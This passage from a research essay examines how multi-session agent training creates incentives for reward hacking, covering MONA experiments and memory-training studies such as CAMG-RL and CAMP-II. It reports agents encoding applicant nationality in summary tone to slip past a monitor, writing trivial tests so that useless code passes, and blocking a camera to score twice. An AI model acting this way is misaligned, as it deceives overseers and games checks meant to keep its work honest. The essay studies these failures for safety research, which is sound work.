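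In one experiment that closely resembles writing a note for a later session, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers made up the data so that the "correct" decision always matched nationality and matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher because it had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, which a monitor failed to catch. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this agent's decisions scored much worse against the biased labels. An agent trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little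 difference.

In another setting, the model writes ten tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. A second model checks that the tests are correct, but not that they cover the problem. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. The agent trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but did better on a separate set of good tests.

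The remaining setting is a small grid in which an agent is meant to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in a second box and score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates from data released by Farquhar and colleagues. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of episodes and did the intended task in 7.7%. With MONA, these rates were 0.0% and 99.9%. In a further test, training with MONA removed the behaviour from an agent that had started with it.

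The researchers designed all three settings to provoke multi-step reward hacking, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it happens in ordinary training. The results do show that it can arise just from letting later reward count towards earlier steps.

### Losing the useful note as well

If MONA were applied to sessions without its approval term, *g* would be 0, and the agent would not benefit from changing session 2 or preparing for it. Every row of the first table would then show a loss, so training would discourage the useful note as well as the four harmful actions.

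Approval could lead the agent to write the note again. If an overseer reads the note and correctly predicts that it will raise success from 40% to 70%, they can immediately add 0.3 to the reward. The note's net gain is then 0.25, the same as when training included session 2, but without the noise from lucky and unlucky second sessions. The overseer would add nothing for an instruction to skip most of the work. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that MONA learns the best policy if the approval equals the future reward expected under the best possible policy.

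Real overseers know much less than that. Like the memory writer, an overseer reading Monday's conversation doesn't know what the user will ask on Friday. They would probably approve a note about a penicillin allergy, because allergies obviously matter. But a note would get no reward for a detail that matters later for a reason nobody foresaw, and learning to keep such details is one of the main reasons to reward later success. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and that MONA would have been unlikely to learn.

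Improving the overseer's guesses by checking what actually happens later can bring the original problem back. In the loan setting, the researchers gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model and used its decision as the approval. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the frozen model to take nationality into account. A memory writer trained with a frozen reader could learn to influence that reader in the same way.

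The agent can also write notes that only look useful. MONA doesn't prevent this, because the agent can mislead the overseer in a single step. TRUSTMEM combines a verifier's approval with a reward from later questions, and its verifier can be misled in the same way.

Heath tried replacing perfect approval in the camera setting with simple models that learned to predict good and bad behaviour. The best version never scored twice, but it did the intended task in only 11.9% of episodes. An agent that rarely does the intended task has little chance to cheat, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The runs were also short, at no more than 3,072 training steps compared with about a million in the original, and longer training might have produced either a competent agent or a cheating one. Most runs used a single random seed.

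A compromise is to count real reward for a few steps and rely on approval after that. In the first table, when one later session is counted, the agent still gains from writing the useful note and no longer gains from searching for a grader flaw, but it still gains from the other three actions. In the camera setting, noisy approval worked better when real reward was counted over somewhat more steps, but counting too many brought the cheating back. Finding the right number may take trial and error, since Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which an agent that looks two steps ahead gets less total reward than one that looks one step ahead.

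### Long tasks already create these incentives

One could reply that multi-session training adds nothing new. A coding agent working on one task for hundreds of turns can also write weak tests early, discover a flaw in the grader or put off difficult work, and its reward at the end covers all of those turns. MONA's experiments all took place within single tasks. If developers accept these incentives in long tasks, it would be odd to reject them only when the agent loses its transcript partway through.

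This is mostly right about flaws in the grader and shortcuts, which depend on how many steps share a reward rather than on where the sessions end. It is less convincing about steering, because the user has usually made the request before the agent starts a single task, whereas across sessions the agent can influence what the user asks for next. Notes can also outlast the training episode and affect work that no grader will score.

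Separate sessions also make the behaviour harder to spot. In one long transcript, a reviewer can see the agent find a shortcut, write it down and use it. If the agent writes the shortcut down in one session and uses it in the next, a reviewer who reads only the second session sees an agent following its project notes, and would have to read the first to find out where the instruction came from.

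## Testing whether the training cures neglect of later sessions

An agent may score higher after multi-session training because it no longer undervalues later sessions, because it takes better notes, or because it has learned to use the tools. Telling these explanations apart requires checking which later events can affect the reward for a write, making sure that writing has an immediate downside for the agent, counting how often it writes without being told to, removing the memory to see whether the agent needed it, and trying longer gaps and unfamiliar tasks.

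The most useful measurements come from CAMG-RL, which trains an agent to keep files as memory, and from its successor, CAMP-II. *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, November 2026) describes CAMP-II, which keeps the memory files but replaces the task reward with a larger teacher model's score for every token the agent writes.

### How far the reward reaches

| Method | What can happen between a write and the last reward for it | Does the writer inherit its own earlier writes? |
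|---|---|---|
| Memory-R1, one-operation version | Nothing, as the question comes at once | No, GPT-4o-mini built the bank |
| Hindsight Memory-PRM | The rest of one session of about 22 turns | Yes, from one of eight banks picked at random |
| Hy-Memory | The rest of a window of about 50 turns | Yes, but only from the best of eight banks |
| MEM1 | The rest of one task, at most 20 turns | Yes, until the task ends |
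| Mem-α | The remaining chunks of a text, usually fewer than ten | Yes |
| *Learning to Remember* | The remaining chunks, then separate question sessions | Yes |
| SAGE | One more task, and only through the bonus for reuse | Yes |
| CAMG-RL in Shop | Up to five more purchases, each in its own session | Yes |
| Memory-R2, global reward | Up to 31 more sessions | Yes |
| CAMP-II | Nothing, as the teacher sees only what the agent has seen so far | Yes |

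Trainers can check the middle column without training anything by changing the reward in a later session of a recorded rollout and recomputing the advantage of an early write. If the advantage stays the same, the early write gets no credit for the later reward. The last column matters because an agent that always starts from a prepared memory bank never has to work with its own mistakes.

This audit shows what the agent could have learned from the reward, but not how it behaves. CAMP-II has no reward reach, yet it outperformed CAMG-RL's method when the same team compared them.

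### Whether writing costs anything now

In Memory-R1, Mem-α, Memory-R2 and Hy-Memory, the writer's only job is to maintain the memory bank. Some of these systems penalise a large bank, but the writer has no other task, so it can't favour the present session over later ones. A higher score means it has become better at writing memory, but doesn't show whether it ever undervalued the future. The same is true of most designs that score memory by question answering, including Memory-R2, which has the longest reach in the table.

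CAMG-RL's agents do have other work. In Shop, the agent can spare a turn for a note fairly easily, since it has 42 turns and the successful cake-shopping episode described earlier needed only 35. Turns are scarcer in Coding, where the agent has 40 and ran out in 35 of the 128 test episodes without submitting a repair. In each quarter of training, the agent tried to use memory in between 19% and 30% of its responses across the four environments, so memory took up a substantial part of the budget.

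However, the agent has little choice about its most important write, because the software won't open the next session in Shop until the agent has saved a checkpoint file. Saving that file therefore doesn't show that the agent would give up something in the current session to do better in a later one.

### How often the agent writes unprompted

Luo and colleagues therefore excluded the required checkpoint when they counted CAMG-RL's memory use. They counted *complete chains*, in which the agent saves something, later retrieves it, and then uses a retrieved fact in the task. The share of training episodes with a complete chain rose from 8.0% (roughly 250 episodes) in the first quarter of training to 20.9% (roughly 670) in the last.

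Part of the rise came from fewer failed commands. The share of memory operations that ran correctly rose from 72.8% to 86.8%. If a chain needs one successful write and one successful read, this alone would multiply the number of chains by about 1.4. The number actually grew by a factor of 2.6, so the agent also seems to have used memory in more episodes.

It also had more opportunities to do so. A wrong purchase ends a Shop episode, so an agent that shops better reaches more sessions in which an old note could help. A quarter of the training episodes are from Shop, and chains in most of those would be enough to produce the 20.9%. Counting chains per opportunity rather than per episode would remove this problem.

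The notes in Shop may not be entirely voluntary either. The CAMG-RL agent wrote "+Confirmed cake flavor: chocolate", and the CAMP-II agent wrote "+Confirmed upholstery material: velvet". Two agents trained separately are unlikely to invent the same plus sign, so the instructions or the model's earlier training probably suggested the format.

A low count can also have causes other than neglect. For example, an agent may rarely write because its tools are unfamiliar. During the same training, AgeMem's agent tried to use its special memory tools only 53 times in 261,941 responses. Of these attempts, 49 were malformed and one ran. When Luo and colleagues used AgeMem's original training method, which rewards tool use directly, 14.1% of episodes in the last quarter contained a complete chain. In the CAMP-II experiments, memory actions made up 21.6% of a small model's actions when it used files,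 but 7.8% when it used special tools.

CAMP-II provides better evidence that agents write notes voluntarily. Luo and colleagues removed the checkpoint requirement, so the software cleared the context whether or not the agent had saved anything. The trained agent's average score fell only from 64.6% to 62.6%, and it still completed every Shop episode. Later purchases in Shop depend on earlier ones, so the agent presumably kept writing notes. An agent trained without the requirement from the start scored 64.0%.

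They also tracked the agent over 65 episodes of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that it had not trained on. It wrote its continuation note 5.2 times per episode and read it 5.0 times, compared with 1.7 and 2.1 for the same model before training. But 87% of the trained agent's writes came just as the software cleared the context. Many of these were probably required checkpoints, and an agent that works for longer will reach more of them.

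Consistent note-taking doesn't guarantee success. In 94 episodes of CAMG-RL's Coding tests, the agent's context was cleared, and the agent wrote a checkpoint and read it back every time. It repaired the software in 12 of these episodes (13%), compared with 22 of the 34 (65%) that fitted in one context. The notes didn't necessarily do harm, since hard repairs take longer and are more likely to outgrow one context. But we can't tell whether the notes helped by counting how often the agent wrote and read them.

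### What happens when the memory disappears

To test whether CAMG-RL's agent used its notes, Luo and colleagues paused test episodes right after the software first cleared the context. They continued each episode in three ways: with the agent's own memory files, with the same files emptied, and with text of similar length from another task in the same environment. Everything else stayed the same, including any code the agent had edited.

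Emptying the files lowered average success by 14.1 percentage points. Shop had the largest drop, at 29.4 points, about what one would expect if the agent had to guess. In the earlier phone-case example, half the time an agent with no note would pick the wrong curtains and miss three of its six purchases, lowering its average score by 25 points.

Replacing the agent's notes with another task's lowered average success by 11.5 points, slightly less than emptying the files did. Notes from another task may still remind the agent how to proceed in that environment, but they can also mislead it. Swapping notes lowered success most in DeepResearch, by 16.7 points. In a similar test of CAMP-II, agents did best with their own memory, worse with another episode's, and worst with none.

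These tests show that the trained agents rely on what they saved, but not that training taught them to, because an untrained agent might rely on its notes just as much. To test the effect of training, Luo and colleagues trained another CAMG-RL agent with the same rewards but excluded every response that touched a memory file from the policy update. The agent could still use memory, but its memory use was never directly reinforced or penalized. Its average success was 21.1%, compared with 54.4% for the full method and 17.4% before training.

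That is a large effect, but the excluded responses include the required checkpoints. An agent that doesn't learn to save a valid checkpoint can't get past the first purchase in Shop, however well it judges what to remember. The experiment therefore shows that learning to operate the memory files was essential, but it doesn't separate that from learning to value later sessions.

CAMP-II's version has a better control. When Luo and colleagues removed the teacher's guidance on tokens written to memory, most of the improvement disappeared. When they removed it from the same number of randomly chosen tokens, the score stayed at 63.3%, so having less guidance does not by itself explain the loss.

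Another result suggests that training can produce the opposite of neglect, where the agent puts saving notes ahead of the current task. When the researchers blocked every memory file except the required checkpoint, the fully trained CAMG-RL agent's Shop score fell to 0%. The first purchase doesn't depend on memory, so the agent failed to complete even that one. It kept trying to write its usual files. An agent trained under the restriction from the start put its notes in the checkpoint instead and averaged 41.8% across the four environments. The fully trained agent had apparently learned a fixed routine of saving before buying, rather than learning to judge when a note was worth the effort.

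A deletion test works only if the agent can't recover the information some other way. In *MemGym*, Xu and colleagues compared the same models with and without a memory module that condensed their history. On software repairs, the module made no difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and lowered the success of two other models by 1.0 and 3.2 points. The agent's progress was already in the code, which it could read again. The module helped Claude Haiku 4.5 by up to 8.7 points on customer-service dialogues and up to 4.3 points on web tasks, where earlier information is harder to find again. The size of the dialogue gain is uncertain, because Haiku's score without memory was 50.0% in one comparison and 57.6% in another on the same 288 tasks.

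Xu and colleagues also built questions about code and checked whether the intended memory was enough to answer each one, whether distracting text led to the same answer, and whether the question gave the answer away. When they relied on a single check, 62% of the questions that passed were what they called false positives. Researchers should run similar checks on their tasks before deleting an agent's memory.

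### Longer gaps and unfamiliar tasks

An agent that has stopped neglecting later sessions should also write notes for sessions further away than any in its training. CAMG-RL's results can't show whether its agent does this, because the Shop episodes have six sessions in both training and testing. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that CAMG-RL's memory covers only one episode and one user.

The tests on new tasks provide little evidence about memory. On SWE-bench Verified, the trained agent roughly doubled the original model's score, but the software cleared the context only 0.78 times per episode. The untrained models also used automatic summaries instead of memory files, so the comparison varies both the training and the memory method. On MLE-bench Lite, a set of 22 machine-learning competitions, the trained agent won one medal and the original model won none. CAMP-II improved its small model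 by 6.9 points on both Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, but these benchmarks also test one task at a time.

Several benchmarks could provide a harder test. *EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers both memory within one episode and memory that carries over to later ones. It compares 15 memory systems, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2. In one test, an agent built up memory in one environment, then used that memory in another without updating it. Memory from one set of software tools usually helped with another set. Memory from simulated household chores was less reliable and sometimes made the agent worse at different chores.

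Memory systems also helped less when the model could see more of the conversation. With only 16,000 tokens of a tool-use conversation in view, the model completed 28.5% of tasks without a memory system and 43.0% with the best one. With 128,000 tokens, it completed 39.5% and 48.0%, and several memory systems did worse than none. An agent that fails to take notes could therefore still do well on a test that leaves plenty of history in view.

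Wang and colleagues also conclude that memory helps on hard tasks and can hurt on easy ones. The best memory system scored 13.0% on their hard questions, compared with 0.0% without memory, and 50.0% on their easy ones, compared with 52.1%. But they sorted the questions by how well DeepSeek-V3.2 had done on them without memory, so the "hard" group also contains questions on which the model had just been unlucky. The group's score would tend to rise on a second attempt even if memory did nothing.

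MemoryArena, another benchmark from 2026, more closely resembles an assistant working with a returning user. According to Luo and colleagues, it tests whether agents keep and apply information across sessions that depend on each other. Wang and colleagues classify it as testing memory only within an episode, presumably because they count a series of linked sessions as one episode.

To show what reinforcement learning changed, researchers would need to run the same model on these benchmarks after single-session training and after multi-session training. Running existing memory systems on them can't show this.

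### How much was learning the interface

CAMP-II came with a revised set of environments, three of which also appeared in the first set. The revision changed the tool format and the rewards, and raised the limit on the agent's input from about 31,000 tokens to 66,000. In Shop, the turn limit rose from 42 to 64, and one turn could now contain up to ten tool calls. Shop kept the same 720 products and the same kinds of dependency, and the software still cleared the transcript after every purchase.

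The table shows success rates in per cent for Qwen3.5-4B.

| | Shop | Coding | AutoResearch | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First version, untrained | 11.6 | 10.9 | 10.2 | 10.9 |
| First version, task reward | 97.1 | 26.6 | 38.3 | 54.0 |
| Revised version, untrained | 77.3 | 27.3 | 46.1 | 50.2 |
| Revised version, task reward | 85.2 | 32.0 | 38.3 | 51.8 |
| Revised version, CAMP-II | 100.0 | 37.5 | 64.1 | 67.2 |

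The untrained model's Shop score rose from 11.6% to 77.3%. The real improvement is even larger, because the first version gave credit for each correct purchase, while the revised version counts an episode only if all six are correct. To get all six right 77.3% of the time, a model has to get each one right about 96% of the time. Such a model doesn't seem to neglect later sessions, at least when the software reminds it to save a checkpoint.

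In all three environments, the revision alone raised the untrained model's score most of the way to CAMG-RL's trained score, or past it. Training on task reward added 43 points to the average score in the first version and less than two in the revised one. The second figure may be too low, because the retrained model had half as many training episodes and its AutoResearch score fell. The larger input limit also reduced the need for memory in Coding and AutoResearch. Even so, the most natural reading is that the first agent mainly learned to work with an awkward interface and a tight budget, which is useful but doesn't cure neglect of later sessions.

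### Guidance from a teacher instead of later reward

CAMP-II uses *on-policy distillation*, in which the student model does the task itself and a larger, frozen teacher scores each token the student writes. The advantage of a token is

$$A = \log q - \log p,$$

where $p$ is the probability the student gave the token and $q$ the probability the teacher gave it. If the student is recording the customer's sofa and writes "velvet" with probability 0.3, while the teacher would have written it with probability 0.6, the advantage is +0.69 and training makes the word more likely. If the teacher's probability were 0.15, the advantage would be −0.69.

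Luo and colleagues used a 27-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. The student averaged 64.6% over five environments, compared with 54.2% for the same model trained on task reward and 45.3% for the untrained model. CAMP-II's average had a standard deviation of 0.5 points across five training runs.

The comparison between these two ways of assigning credit is unfair because the teacher provides information that a reward doesn't contain. The teacher averaged 76.0% and completed every Shop episode, and its guidance covered everything the student did, including shopping and programming. Still, the result shows that an agent can learn useful memory habits without any reward from later sessions. The teacher has much the same role as the overseer in MONA.

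The teacher, like the student, has to predict what will matter later. Luo and colleagues tested the teacher by giving it two notes and the task that one of them belonged to. It preferred the matching note 76.5% of the time when the notes were files and 63.8% when the agent had written them with special memory tools. When they replaced a note's key information with information from a different task, the teacher preferred the original in all 60 cases with files. But recognising that a note belongs to the current task is easier than predicting which of its facts later sessions will need. If the teacher undervalues later sessions, the student will learn to undervalue them too.

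### An experiment that could settle the question

The most direct test of neglect would compare one model's note-taking before and after training on single-session reward. Neither CAMG-RL nor CAMP-II includes a version whose reward stops at the end of each session. The closest comparison so far is a version of SAGE that scored each task separately, whose result differed from the full method's by three of 56 scenarios.

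A decisive experiment could use episodes like those in Shop, with the same starting model, sessions and number of updates for every agent. Only the reward would differ:

- For the *single-session* agent, each action earns reward only from its own session, and writing a note has a price.
- For the *multi-session* agent, each action also earns reward from all later sessions, and notes have the same price.
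- For the *free-note* agent, reward stops at the end of the session, but notes cost nothing.

All three agents would go through all six sessions, to give them the same chance to learn the shop and its tools. The software would clear the transcript whether or not the agent had written anything, and would never ask for a checkpoint. At first it should also place any saved notes in the next session's context, so that an agent doesn't stop writing notes only because it has stopped reading them. The researchers should decide in advance which version of each agent to test, because picking the version that did best over many sessions would select for attention to later sessions in all three groups.

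The price should vary between episodes, and the agent should see it before deciding. This would turn neglect into a number. In the toy case, a note that the agent is certain to read raises later success by 0.30, so an agent that gives later sessions full weight should pay up to 0.30 for it. In general, the highest price it should pay is

$$\text{highest price} = g \times p \times \text{benefit},$$

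where $g$ is the weight on later reward and $p$ is the chance of reading the note. If the agent stops writing once the price passes 0.06, it is behaving as if $g$ were 0.2. The benefit has to come from the agent's own notes, which researchers can measure by deleting them and continuing the episode. Otherwise an agent that writes poor notes, and sensibly declines to pay for them, would look neglectful.

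In some test episodes, the software should require the agent to write a note. If the single-session agent's notes are as useful as the multi-session agent's, it has the skill but does not use it when notes are optional. In other episodes, session 1 should make it clear that no note will be needed, for instance because the customer is buying a one-off gift and closing the account. An agent that writes a note anyway has learned to write notes as a routine, as the CAMG-RL agent may have done.

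| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The single-session agent writes less than it did before training, and the free-note and multi-session agents don't | Single-session training causes neglect, and rewarding later sessions prevents it |
| All three write equally often, but the multi-session agent's notes are more useful | Multi-session training improves skill, and neglect was not the problem |
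| The multi-session agent writes at any price, even when no note is needed | It has learned a routine |
| The multi-session agent's advantage disappears with longer gaps or new tasks | It has learned when notes pay in the training episodes, but not to value later sessions in general |

To test longer gaps, the researchers could train agents on notes that become useful within five sessions, then test them on gaps of 10, 20 and 40 sessions, with unrelated sessions in between. To test new tasks, customer-service dialogues and web tasks would be better than software repairs, where the code itself preserves much of the agent's progress. The same agents should also face some of the temptations from the previous section, such as a repair that earns more reward if left until tomorrow. If a multi-session agent writes more notes but also postpones more repairs, it would have learned to value later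 reward in a way its users didn't want.

The experiment is feasible, since fifteen training runs would take about 2,400 GPU-hours if each used as much compute as a CAMG-RL run. CAMG-RL's average success varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 2.9 points. If the variation is similar here, five runs per agent would give the researchers about an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference in average success. To tell whether an agent writes notes in 60% or 70% of episodes, they would need about 360 test episodes for each agent at each price.
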